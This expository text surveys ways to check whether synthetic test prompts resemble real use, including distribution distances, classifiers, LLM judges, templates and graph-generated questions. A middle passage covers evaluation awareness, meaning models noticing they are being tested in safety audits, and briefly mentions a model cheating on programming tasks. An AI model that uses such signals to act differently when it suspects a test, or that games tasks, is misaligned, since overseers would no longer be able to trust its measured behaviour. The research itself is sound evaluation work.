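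*CASTLE* (2026), a method for generating search queries, shows why a tester should compare the whole distribution and not only its spread. Of the queries from one rival generator, 97.7% had nine words or more, while real users' queries were short. The generated queries still varied widely in length, which could pass for human variety. The rival generator's KL divergence from real queries, based on word counts, was 12.91, compared with 1.01 for CASTLE.

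Meaning and behaviour are harder to sort into categories than length. A common solution is to convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and use an algorithm to group the embeddings into clusters, which serve as the categories. *MAUVE*, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, works this way. It compares the two sets with many mixtures of them, not only the half-and-half mixture used in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and condenses the results into one score. Unlike with the distances above, a higher score means a closer match.

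*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to 24 *user simulators*, language models that play the user over several turns. For each real WildChat conversation, a simulator received a summary of the user's goal and held its own conversation with an assistant. Another language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers embedded these descriptions and sorted them into 500 clusters.

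Two sets of real conversations about coding had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028. This provides a baseline for judging the simulators' scores, which ranged from 0.246 to 0.608.

When Mehri and colleagues embedded the conversations themselves instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users. They attribute this to overlap in words and subject matter, which is expected because each simulator had been given a real user's goal. The result can therefore depend on what is embedded. The number of clusters mattered much less, and the simulators ranked in nearly the same order with anywhere from 50 to 2,000 clusters.

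### Training a classifier

A *classifier two-sample test* compares real and synthetic prompts without sorting them into categories. The tester trains a program to tell the two apart, then measures its accuracy on prompts left out of training. If those prompts are half real and half synthetic, an accuracy of 50% means that the program found no usable difference.

The best accuracy a classifier can achieve is ½ (1 + total variation distance). To achieve it, the classifier assigns each kind of prompt to the source that produces it more often. In the example above, it would label short prompts real and all others synthetic. It would correctly label 60% of the real prompts and 100% of the synthetic ones, an average of 80%, which matches ½ (1 + 0.6) = 0.8.

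A classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. For each simulator, Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embedded descriptions of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations, holding back a fifth for testing. Accuracy ranged from 90.92% to 99.63%, so even the most lifelike simulator was at a total variation distance of at least about 0.82 from real users. An accuracy near 50% might only mean that the classifier was weak or had too few examples.

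High accuracy can mislead too, because a classifier can use any difference between the two sets. If the office's real messages come from a database that deletes line breaks, a classifier could separate them from synthetic prompts almost perfectly without detecting anything about how people write. Testers should check which features the classifier relies on. They should also keep all prompts from one template on the same side of the split between training and testing, or the classifier can succeed by memorising templates. Even a genuine difference may be harmless. If every synthetic prompt ends in a full stop and few real ones do, the sets are easy to separate, but the target model may answer both in the same way.

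### Asking a language model

Human raters are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model as the judge. In the simplest version, the model reads one text and rates how real it seems.

Such ratings can be badly biased. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), a judge estimated how likely answers to coursework questions were to have come from a language model. On a reflective question, the estimates averaged 87.0 for generated answers and 68.8 for those of real students. On a short-answer question, the judge rated real students' answers as more likely to be artificial than generated ones, at 74.1 against 68.6. When the generator added typos and spellings such as "becoz", the average for its answers fell to 51.7.

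Porada and colleagues found the opposite bias. They showed GPT-5.4 one complete transcript at a time, 50 real and 50 synthetic, and it called 91 of them real. If they had shown it only the synthetic ones, they could have reported that 82% passed as real. In early experiments, they had a Claude model judge transcripts it had written itself. It typically accepted them in the first round, even when they still had obvious signs of being synthetic, so they switched to Gemini.

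Another measure is how often the target model says, in its answer or its visible reasoning, that it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. In an update to Petri, a tool for automated safety tests, Anthropic revised its scenarios to reduce these statements. It expected unstated awareness to fall as well but had no concrete evidence of how much. The count also depends on how much of a model's reasoning its developer reveals. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) could always read the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only summaries from Claude Opus 4.8 and sometimes nothing from GPT-5.5. They treat stated awareness as a lower bound on evaluation awareness.

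In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) preferred to compare tests with real transcripts. They studied tests in which one language model, the *auditor*, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the target model's surroundings, for example by making up the output when the target runs a program. A judge reads a test transcript beside a real one and ranks the two by realism. The researchers repeat this with 25 or 30 real transcripts. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic.

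One objection to the older measures was that a model can suspect a test without saying so. Another was that nobody knows how well calibrated a judge's single ratings are, and this worry proved justified. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated real transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it sometimes confidently labelled real sessions with the coding tool Claude Code as tests. Its scores also bunched around a few values. The win rate rose more smoothly as transcripts improved, which made it more useful for refining a generator. All three measures agreed that giving the auditor real materials made its tests more realistic.

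But a perfectly realistic test won't necessarily score 50%. When Kissane and colleagues compared pairs of real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 usually picked WildChat conversations with harmful requests as less realistic. A test about harmful requests would therefore lose to ordinary coding sessions even if every word came from a real user. The comparison is fair only if the real transcripts cover similar subjects, and such transcripts are hard to find.

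The win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon paired ten test transcripts with ten real ones from WildChat and varied which came first. Judges found the same test transcript more realistic when it came second. The win rate shifted by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with the more capable Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, and described the same transcript as genuine research when it came second.

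Showing each pair in both orders doesn't fully correct for position bias. A judge that always chose the second transcript would produce a balanced win rate of 50%, the same score a flawless imitation would get. If a judge chooses by position in some share of pairs and by content in the rest, the position-based choices add half of that share to the win rate. For Sonnet 4.5, a shift of 30 to 43 points would contribute about 15 to 21 points.

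Menon found a larger inflation than this. When the judges rated transcripts one at a time, no test transcript had a higher average score than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When they compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the tests won 28 to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4.4 to 7% with Opus 4.5. The study was small, with two scenarios and two judges from one company, and it doesn't settle whether single or paired ratings better reflect the awareness that testers care about. Still, Sonnet 4.5 separated the transcripts better in Menon's experiment when it saw them singly, so its win rate in pairs doesn't give the near upper bound on awareness that Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest you get by asking a model to tell tests from real use.

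Ahlqvist and colleagues balanced the order of the transcripts and still found that the win rate doesn't behave like a single scale. They compared ordinary automated tests with tests that ran the target model inside real coding software. Against real sessions, the ordinary tests won slightly more often (15.8%) than the tests in real software (13.6%). But when the judge compared the two kinds of test directly, it preferred the ones in real software 59.2% of the time. A transcript may be convincing in one respect and unconvincing in another, and which respect counts depends on the transcript it is compared with. The win rate is useful for comparing versions of a generator with the same judge and the same real transcripts, but a figure such as 30% means little by itself.

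### Comparing the results

Besides examining the prompts, a tester can check whether real and synthetic prompts lead to the same conclusions by running several target models on both and comparing the models' scores and rankings. The usual measure of *rank agreement*, *Kendall's tau*, is the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Four models form six pairs, so if the tests disagree about one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For Models A and B from the earlier example, where the synthetic test favoured the wrong model, tau is −1.

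Comparing how systems perform on real and synthetic prompts comes closest to what the tester wants to know, and it can reveal differences that no single prompt shows. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tested systems that look up pages to answer questions. A trivial system that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, scored 0.545 on real questions but 0.233 on synthetic ones. Real users kept asking about the same few pages, while the generator spread its questions across the whole collection. *Mirage*, a set of 17 measures for synthetic contact-centre conversations, covers features such as emotional arcs and disfluencies, but part of its evidence that these conversations fall short is that systems optimised on them consistently did worse.

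Agreement in scores can be a coincidence. In the formula from the previous section, a generator might overstate failures by 8 points through its mix of prompts and understate them by 8 points through its phrasing. These errors would cancel out, but only until a new model changed one of them. Including very weak and very strong models can also inflate tau, because almost any test would put them in the right order.

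Comparing results also requires real prompts with reliable scores, which testers often lack. Porada and colleagues could check only eight real meetings. On these, giving a Gemini-based system more context raised the faithfulness of its summaries by 0.13 on a five-point scale, and they note that the direction agrees with their main result. But on synthetic meetings, the Gemini system's faithfulness score fell slightly with full context. The check therefore gives stronger support to their general conclusion that context helps than to this faithfulness score.

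### When every prompt looks real

A set of prompts can be unrealistic even if every prompt in it is a perfect imitation. A generator that copied one genuine message a thousand times would pass any test that examined prompts one at a time. For AvalancheBench, Kłeczek and colleagues had experts judge individual items but didn't ask them to validate how often each kind occurred.

Chalkidis's collections have a similar gap, by design. Among 106 information-seeking prompts about Israel and Palestine from public chat logs, 97 were neutral and 9 took a side. The generated set is divided equally among neutral, pro-Israel and pro-Palestine prompts, so its total variation distance from the logs is 0.58. The equal split is reasonable for comparing how a model treats the two sides, but it would be a poor choice for estimating how often users get a slanted answer. Chalkidis also doesn't regard the logs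 as representative of real traffic. The same problem occurs within a conversation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that a tool for writing more realistic prompts improved the first message of a test but not the complete transcript.

Naturalness doesn't guarantee a correct score either. Kissane and colleagues' more realistic tests didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on programming tasks, so the artificial versions may have been adequate for that model and behaviour. More realism can even make a test worse. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had auditors revise every message to look more like real use, the tests drifted away from the behaviour they were meant to measure. With GPT-5.5 as the target, a score for keeping to the assigned purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The passport office could make the same mistake if it revised its prompts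 about children travelling with one parent until they sounded natural but no longer mentioned the absent parent.

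## What do templates do to the measurement?

A template prevents that mistake because the tester can put "with one parent" in the fixed part of every prompt. But it also makes the prompts formulaic, which can affect the answers.

### Testing one behaviour at a time

Templated tests became popular as a way to find faults. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language programs one behaviour at a time, as engineers test other software. One test checked whether sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive, negative or neutral, can handle negation. They wrote the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" and listed fillers for each gap, such as "didn't" and "can't say I", "love" and "like", "food" and "flight". The software produced every combination, and Google's commercial classifier mislabelled 76.4%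 of them.

CheckList also includes tests that don't require a right answer. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets about airlines, the output of Google's classifier changed in 20.8% of cases. In a *directional test*, the change should move the output in a particular direction. The researchers added insults such as "You are lame" to the tweets, and in 34.6% of cases the classifier rated the longer tweet as more positive. Both tests can start from organic text, so the tester invents only the change.

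Some templated sentences are very odd, such as those that put a remark in the middle of a negation ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"). Classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on at least 98% of these, and a research model that scored 94.8% on a standard benchmark failed on 30%. These results show that the classifiers mishandle a negation when something interrupts it, which is the kind of claim for which Mook defended artificial experiments. They don't measure how often a company will misread its reviews, because few customers write this way. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

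### The same question in other words

Researchers have also used templates to score models for bias. Artificial wording matters more here than in testing for bugs, because a bug found with artificial wording is still a bug, but a bias score is supposed to describe the model in general.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of earlier bias tests while keeping their meaning. One of these tests measures whether a model associates personality traits more with men or with women, using the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]". With the original wording, the model associated 21.74% of positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 66.52%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6.09%. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have reported that the model favours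 men or that it favours women.

Across four tasks, the change in the average bias measure ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. The 81% reduction was small in absolute terms, from −0.037 to 0.007, because the measure was already close to zero. In the sentiment test, 13 of 40 reworded templates changed the verdict about gender bias. In nine of those cases a significant difference became insignificant, which a small change can cause, and only one reversed direction. The evidence from the trait test is stronger. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models.

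The format of the answer matters too. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. The paper found that without such prompts, one version of GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer to only one of the 62 propositions. Models usually replied that they had no opinions, and often set out both sides.

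They then forced the models to choose and varied only the wording of the question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5's position on the compass moved further than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions in 2020. Its answers to 23 of the propositions switched between agreement and disagreement.

Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post about each proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text, and it never did the reverse. Averaging over more multiple-choice wordings wouldn't remove a shift that always goes the same way. Free text was an imperfect reference too, because the prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, which many users wouldn't do, and the model contradicted itself on 13 propositions depending on the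 wording. They recommend using tests that match likely use, trying many wordings, and limiting conclusions to the setting tested.

A template can also reveal what the tester is looking for. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six models unfinished sentences such as "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by a physical attribute, and replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun" in another version. Models used "they" more often and "he" less often when prompts mentioned gender or contained a test-like instruction. For most models, the total variation distance between the distributions of pronouns under different versions averaged about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models knew they were being tested. A model could produce the same result by imitation if its training data often pairs discussions of gender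 bias with gender-neutral language. Mentioning a gendered pronoun also changes the question, so part of the shift may be unrelated to whether the prompt looks like a test.

### More wordings

Testers have responded by using more wordings. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses three versions each of a prompt's header, instructions and ending, and puts its content in two orders, which gives 54 variants of every prompt. The researchers wrote the pieces by hand because a language model might have added its own biases to the paraphrases. The cost of running so many prompts limited the experiment to three models.

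Rewording can also expose a model trained to look unbiased on one published test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of how models rate places, checked for this with four variants of its template and 500 locations. Neither of the two proprietary models it tested, one of which was GPT-6 Luna, was less biased under the original wording. But one pattern in GPT-6 Luna's answers did depend on the format. The model gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality in every variant except the one with a reversed scale.

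Variants like these show how much a result depends on wording, but testers invented all of them. An average over 54 invented wordings may still be far from the average over what users type. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) proposes replacing templates with realistic questions written by a language model. Another option is to keep the templates but take their wording from users.

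### Templates from real requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took that second approach in *IssueBench*, to test whether models favour one side of a political issue when users ask for help with writing. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed non-English messages and obviously irrelevant ones, such as those about programming, which left 408,100. GPT-4 classified 32,100 of these as related to political issues. The researchers grouped these by similarity and extracted 212 issues, from the Yugoslav Wars to the regulation of cryptocurrency.

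GPT-4 also identified 8,700 requests for help with writing. Four graduate students turned them into templates by replacing the issue with a placeholder and deleting anything else specific to it, along with any words that favoured a side. They kept everything else, including mistakes. One user's request for "a positive poeem about trump getting indicted using the line fat donald" became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

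The prompt set uses 3,916 distinct templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral filler such as "capitalism", a positive one such as "capitalism being good" and a negative one such as "capitalism being bad". Putting every filler into every template gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

The main advantage of templates taken from real requests over invented ones is variety. A researcher would probably think of essays and speeches, but might not think of "a very bad and chaotic rap" or a spy film, which users requested. Röttger and colleagues first ran their experiments with 1,000 of the templates and the neutral fillers. On 180 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half of its replies. That position was neutral on 69 issues and for or against on 111. With so many templates, one strangely worded request can't produce this result.

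The prompts still differ from organic ones. The user who asked about Trump wanted mockery, but the template asks for a poem without specifying an angle. The students wrote 5,362 templates before the researchers removed duplicates, so a request that many users made now counts no more than a rare one, such as the request for a chaotic rap. The researchers also combined every template with every issue, which produced prompts that nobody is likely to have typed, such as one for a chaotic rap about the Yugoslav Wars. The words that describe each issue stay the same across all thousand templates, so if that wording favours one side, adding more templates won't correct it.

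### Real, templated and model-written prompts

Chalkidis tested this weakness in August 2026 by comparing three collections of political prompts. They covered six topics: immigration, climate change, AI adoption, Israel–Palestine, Russia–Ukraine, and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The prompts asked for writing help, information or an opinion, and the user was either neutral or on one of two sides, giving 54 settings (6 × 3 × 3).

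The real prompts came from the chat logs behind IssueBench. The templated collection used 50 of IssueBench's templates for writing, plus 50 for information and 50 for opinion that Chalkidis extracted from real prompts. Extracting these was difficult because most of those prompts don't split neatly into a request and an issue. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the third collection from detailed instructions and 20 real seed prompts per topic. The templated and model-written collections each contained 2,700 prompts, or 50 per setting.

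In Chalkidis's ranking test, the three human and three model raters ranked the prompts in 120 sets, each with one prompt from every collection. They gave rank 1 to the prompt they judged most likely to come from a real person.

| Mean rank given by | Real | Templated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| Three language models | 1.71 | 2.26 | 1.56 |

Both the people and the language models found the templated prompts least realistic, but the models separated them from the rest more sharply. Part of that difference arises because the people gave at least two prompts the same rank in 83% of the sets, which pulls their averages towards 1.

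The guidelines may have influenced both groups. They listed casual wording, typos and missing punctuation as possible signs of a real user, and "survey-like" phrasing as a sign that the prompt did not come from one. In both worked examples, the suggested ranking put a formulaic, template-like prompt last. Claude was told to write casual prompts with informal grammar, so the raters and the generator were working from the same description of a real user. The language models received essentially the same guidelines, so their sharper separation may only mean that they applied the guidelines more consistently.

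The human panel was also small and unusual, with three academics who all worked on AI-related topics. One noticed the repeated fillers but decided not to count them against a prompt. Only 80 different real prompts filled the 120 places, so some appeared more than once. The ranking is reasonable evidence that templated prompts look less natural, but much weaker evidence that Claude's prompts are as natural as real ones, because raters who give most prompts tied ranks would miss a modest difference.

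### How a filler takes a side

An unnatural-looking prompt can still get the same answer as a natural one. To test whether the way the prompts were written affected the answers, Chalkidis gave the templated and model-written prompts to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3. Three other language models rated which side each reply favoured, from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral. The table shows GPT 5.4 mini's average rating for neutral prompts on four of the topics, listing the templated result first. Negative numbers mean a lean towards urgent climate action, Israel or openness to immigration. On the two conflicts, positive numbers mean a lean towards Ukraine or Palestine.

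| Topic | Information | Opinion | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.63 / −0.39 | −1.03 / −0.30 | −1.56 / −0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 0.79 / 0.06 | 1.16 / 0.26 | 1.36 / 0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.09 / −0.02 | −0.46 / 0.00 |
| Israel–Palestine | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.00 |

Across all 18 neutral settings, replies to templated prompts averaged 0.48 points from neutral, and replies to model-written prompts averaged 0.07. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 0.36 and 0.05. A study using templates would report a model that strongly favours climate action and Ukraine, while a study using Claude's prompts would report a nearly neutral one.

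Chalkidis blames the fillers, and the climate filler shows how this can happen. A filler, the text inserted into a template's gap, has to name the topic, fit grammatically into every template and have versions for both sides. The side that favours climate action thinks the change is severe and the policy response inadequate, so the fillers mention both. The neutral version is "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". In an information template, it becomes "give me a description of the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that some response is appropriate. A model that follows this instruction will describe measures against climate change, and the judges will count the reply as favouring those measures.

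Chalkidis had rejected a more suggestive filler that began "the severity of the climate change". That filler led to even more one-sided replies, which supports the explanation.

Fillers also distort the results for users who take a side. The phrase "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine being justified" was meant to express a pro-Russian view, but in requests for information, GPT 5.4 mini's responses to it leaned 0.96 towards Ukraine, compared with 0.10 for Claude's pro-Russian prompts. Chalkidis attributes this to the word "invasion", which the model seems to treat as a criticism. On the strikes against Iran, the filler's wording favoured the same side as the intended stance. Templated requests with a pro-Iranian slant produced a lean of 1.16 towards Iran, compared with 0.23 for the model-written ones. Depending on the filler, templates can therefore make a model appear less or more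 likely to go along with a user's view.

Some templates have a similar fault. "Write a reply to an article about X" doesn't specify what the reply should argue. If X is the claim that the invasion was unjustified, the model could reasonably agree or disagree with it.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, has an even clearer example of a neutral prompt that takes a side. The study filled 77 templates from IssueBench with 107 policy proposals, each a whole proposition, and gave the prompts to six models. One neutral prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", asks for an argument in favour.

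None of the six models mostly opposed any of the 107 neutrally framed proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals may be part of the reason, and their results on gender recognition suggest that it is. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.827 in support of introducing a third legal gender and 0.789 in support of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. These proposals have opposite political aims, so support for both looks more like compliance with the prompt than a position on gender. Testers could routinely check for such compliance by pairing each proposal with its opposite, such as adopting the euro and keeping the krona. If a model supports both, its score mostly reflects the wording.

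### Which method is closer to real use?

The stance experiment shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is closer to real use. Chalkidis didn't run the real prompts because most of the 54 settings had fewer than 20, too few for an estimate in every setting. Only seven settings had more than 50, but all seven were neutral ones, where the two methods disagreed most consistently. One contained 104 neutral requests for information about climate change, twice as many as either constructed collection had in that setting. Even if the logs were unrepresentative, running the prompts that hadn't served as seeds would have provided some reference for real use, and could have shown whether the answers to real users were nearer to −1.63 or −0.39.

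Without that comparison, the low scores for Claude's prompts could have other explanations, such as a difference in what the prompts requested. Chalkidis's instructions defined a neutral writing request as one that asks for balanced, even-handed content. A model that responds with a balanced text is following instructions, so its score of −0.06 on climate change is little evidence of what it does when a user doesn't mention balance. Neutral requests in IssueBench leave the angle open, as many real users do, so the templates may be closer to real use on this point.

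Requests for information differ in subject as well. One of Claude's neutral prompts about climate change was "What was the Kyoto Protocol?" A correct answer can explain the treaty without assessing how severe climate change is. The templated prompts all asked about climate change and policy as a whole, which invites an assessment. Some of the gap may therefore be a difference in mix, as in the earlier formula, because one collection has broad questions and the other has narrow ones. To isolate the filler's effect, a tester would keep the templates and replace only the suspect phrase, for instance with plain "climate change".

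An accurate answer won't necessarily score at the midpoint of the scale either. An accurate overview of climate science will describe warming as serious, and the judges may score that as leaning towards climate action. A score near the midpoint could then mean that the model was evasive, or that the question gave it no reason to mention the science.

The typical size of the effect is also uncertain. Chalkidis reports that the difference between the methods on neutral prompts was unlikely to be chance (p = .001), but the 18 settings share six topics, each with essentially one neutral filler. Two of those topics, climate change and Russia–Ukraine, account for 85% of the total difference. In the other 12 settings, the methods differed by only about 0.1 points on average. So the experiment shows that a filler can badly distort a measurement, but not that fillers usually do. Chalkidis also wrote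 these fillers specially, so the results for IssueBench's own issues may be either less or more distorted.

### What templates do better

Templates remain the better tool for comparisons in which only one thing should change. They can produce *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of prompts that are identical except for one element. In the sentiment test that Seshadri and colleagues examined, paired sentences differed only in whether they referred to a man or a woman. If a classifier consistently scores the two differently, the gendered words are the cause. If a language model wrote the two prompts separately, they would probably also differ in length, tone and detail, and the tester would need many of each to average out those differences.

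IssueBench uses the same templates for the neutral, positive and negative versions of each issue, so Röttger and colleagues could compare what a model writes by default with what it writes on request. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote exclusively in favour of an issue by default, the less often it wrote exclusively against it when asked to (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). This relationship would have been harder to interpret if the negative requests had also been longer or ruder than the neutral ones.

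Templated prompts are also reliably about their intended topic, since the filler names it. When Chalkidis asked people to identify the topic of each prompt, their chance-corrected agreement with the intended label was 1.00 for templated prompts and 0.92 for model-written ones. For language models doing the same task, the figures were 1.00 and 0.76. Some of Claude's prompts referred to "the war" without saying which one, and Chalkidis had them repaired before the stance experiment. Real users write vaguely too, but a tester who wants a separate score for each conflict has to know which conflict a prompt is about.

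The advantage doesn't extend to the user's stance. Raters' agreement with the intended stance label was 0.97 for model-written prompts but 0.69 for templated ones, because raters saw the fillers as taking sides. A tester can therefore choose a template's exact words and still imply a stance they didn't intend.

A template is a good way for the passport office to find out whether the chatbot gives worse answers about Bhutan than about Canada. The office can ask "What documents do I need to renew my passport in [country]?" for each country and compare the replies, preferably using several wordings. It should be more careful if it wants to know whether the chatbot considers the express service worth the money. Almost any chatbot would respond favourably to "Tell me about the benefits of the express service" because it asks only about benefits, and putting the same phrase into a thousand real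 templates would not change that.

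## What happens when test questions are sampled from a graph or a grammar?

Templates work well when prompts should differ in one detail, such as the country. To test whether a model can combine several facts, testers often sample questions from a graph instead. A generator could produce the earlier question about the country whose capital is Ottawa this way. Most of the evidence about such questions comes from *knowledge-base question answering*, in which a program answers questions from a database of facts.

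### From facts to a question

Suppose the passport office stores six facts (the fees are invented).

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | has the capital | Ottawa |
| Canada | issues | Canadian passport |
| Canadian passport | has the renewal fee | $160 |
| Portugal | has the capital | Lisbon |
| Portugal | issues | Portuguese passport |
| Portuguese passport | has the renewal fee | $70 |

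The generator picks a connected path, say from Ottawa through Canada and its passport to the fee. It keeps Ottawa and replaces everything else on the path with unknowns, which gives a formal query:

find x such that capital(y, Ottawa), issues(y, z) and fee(z, x)

The database then supplies the answer. Only Canada fits y, so z is the Canadian passport and x is $160. Next, a program writes the query in awkward English, such as "renewal fee of passport that is issued by country whose capital is Ottawa". Finally, a person or a language model paraphrases it as "What is the renewal fee for a passport issued by the country whose capital is Ottawa?"

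This gives the tester an exact answer and control over the number of reasoning steps. The question about Ottawa needs three facts, and a path that starts at Canada needs only two. If a model gives the correct Canadian fee but fails on the longer question, the extra step is the likely cause. The generator can also add an operation, such as finding which country charges the most.

A grammar does the same with rules that build the formal query and the stiff text together. In *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (Wang, Berant and Liang, 2015), a developer spent about half an hour listing a phrase for each relation in a database. A grammar combined the phrases into text such as "article that has the largest publication date", which crowd workers rewrote as questions such as "what is the newest published article?" These questions were meant to train a program that translates questions into formal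 queries. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from programs trained on generated questions and tested on questions from other sources.

### What people want to know

A graph records which facts are connected, but not which ones people care about. SimpleQuestions, a set of 108,442 questions each based on a single fact sampled from a graph, contains over 3,000 about where someone was born. That number depends on how the database is filled, not on how curious people are about birthplaces.

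Longer paths add combinations that nobody asks for. *On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes building queries by picking a random type of thing in Freebase, a database of 596 million facts, and attaching up to three relations at random. To remove the strangest queries, the researchers estimated how common each part of a query is, mainly from how often web pages mention it, and multiplied the estimates. Their example of an uncommon query is one for the great-great-grandparents of the industrialist Ernest Solvay. It scores low because few people have heard of Solvay and each additional "parent" lowers the product.

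But the multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, so odd combinations of common parts can pass the filter. One question that passed asks in which months New York's average rainfall exceeds 86 mm. Su and colleagues concede that their questions may not match what users want to know. They add that search logs are distorted too, because people who expect a search engine to fail on difficult questions may stop asking them.

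For their GrailQA dataset, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020, *Beyond I.I.D*) had a graduate student check whether a real user could reasonably be expected to ask each query, and 86.5% passed. One of the resulting questions was "How many titles from Netflix have the same genre as The Big Hustle?" Somebody might ask that, but probably not often. This kind of check removes absurd questions, but it doesn't make the remaining ones appear as often as they would in real use.

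Paraphrasing doesn't fully remove the stiff wording either. In GrailQA, an average of 57% of the distinct words used across a paraphrase and its stiff original appeared in both. Gu and colleagues consider this reasonably diverse, and part of the overlap comes from names, which the crowd workers had to keep. But the figure doesn't measure how closely the paraphrases resemble anything users wrote.

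### Separating the queries from the wording

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, measured how much harm comes from generating the wrong queries and how much from wording them unnaturally. They took two existing research datasets as their standard of natural questions: GeoQuery, about American geography, and Scholar, about academic papers. They then generated questions on the same subjects with Wang and colleagues' procedure. Their analysis splits the probability of an example in two:

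p(query and wording) = p(query) × p(wording | query)

This is close to the earlier division into mix and phrasing, with each formal query as its own kind of prompt.

About 1% of GeoQuery's questions involved a negation, such as "state with no rivers", compared with 55% of the generated ones. This is probably because several of the grammar's rules have an optional "not", and the procedure generates every version up to a size limit. Counting questions made up 2% of the generated questions, compared with 10% of GeoQuery's. Herzig and Berant read 100 generated geography questions and judged 31 unlikely to come from a user. Their example of an unlikely query, from Scholar, adds up the publication years of all papers about semantic parsing.

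The generator also missed many queries that people did ask. Its 4,480 geography queries covered the structures of 77% of GeoQuery's questions, and its 2,283 queries about papers covered 64% of Scholar's. Allowing one more level of complexity would have raised coverage to about 90% in both cases, but it would have produced 249,617 geography queries. At the six cents that Herzig and Berant paid per paraphrase, paraphrasing all the geography queries would have cost about $15,000 instead of about $270.

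A program trained on the generated questions answered 79% of the GeoQuery questions whose structure the generator had covered and 11% of the others. For Scholar, the figures were 66% and 5%. The uncovered structures were often more complex, so they may also have been harder.

To isolate the effect of wording, Herzig and Berant converted the formal queries behind the original questions into stiff text and had 12 graduate students paraphrase it. They told the students to depart significantly from the stiff version. The table shows how accurately programs answered the original test questions after training on each kind of material.

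| Training material | GeoQuery | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Original queries, paraphrased by students | 77.7% | 73.5% |
| Generated queries, paraphrased by crowd workers | 61.9% | 40.8% |

The wording alone lowered scores by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar. For instance, one crowd worker wrote "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" where the original question was "What is the longest river in California?" Switching to generated queries lowered scores by another 15.8 and 32.7 points. Since crowd workers replaced the students at that step, some of this further loss may come from wording.

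The effect of wording also depends on the program. It rose to 13.3 and 11.0 points with an older way of representing words. Today's language models have learned from far more text and may lose fewer points, but understanding wording better wouldn't correct a test in which half the questions contain a negation.

Each program scored above 80% on held-out questions of the kind it had trained on. A developer who tested the Scholar program only on generated questions would therefore have estimated a failure rate below 20%, but it failed on 59% of the original questions.

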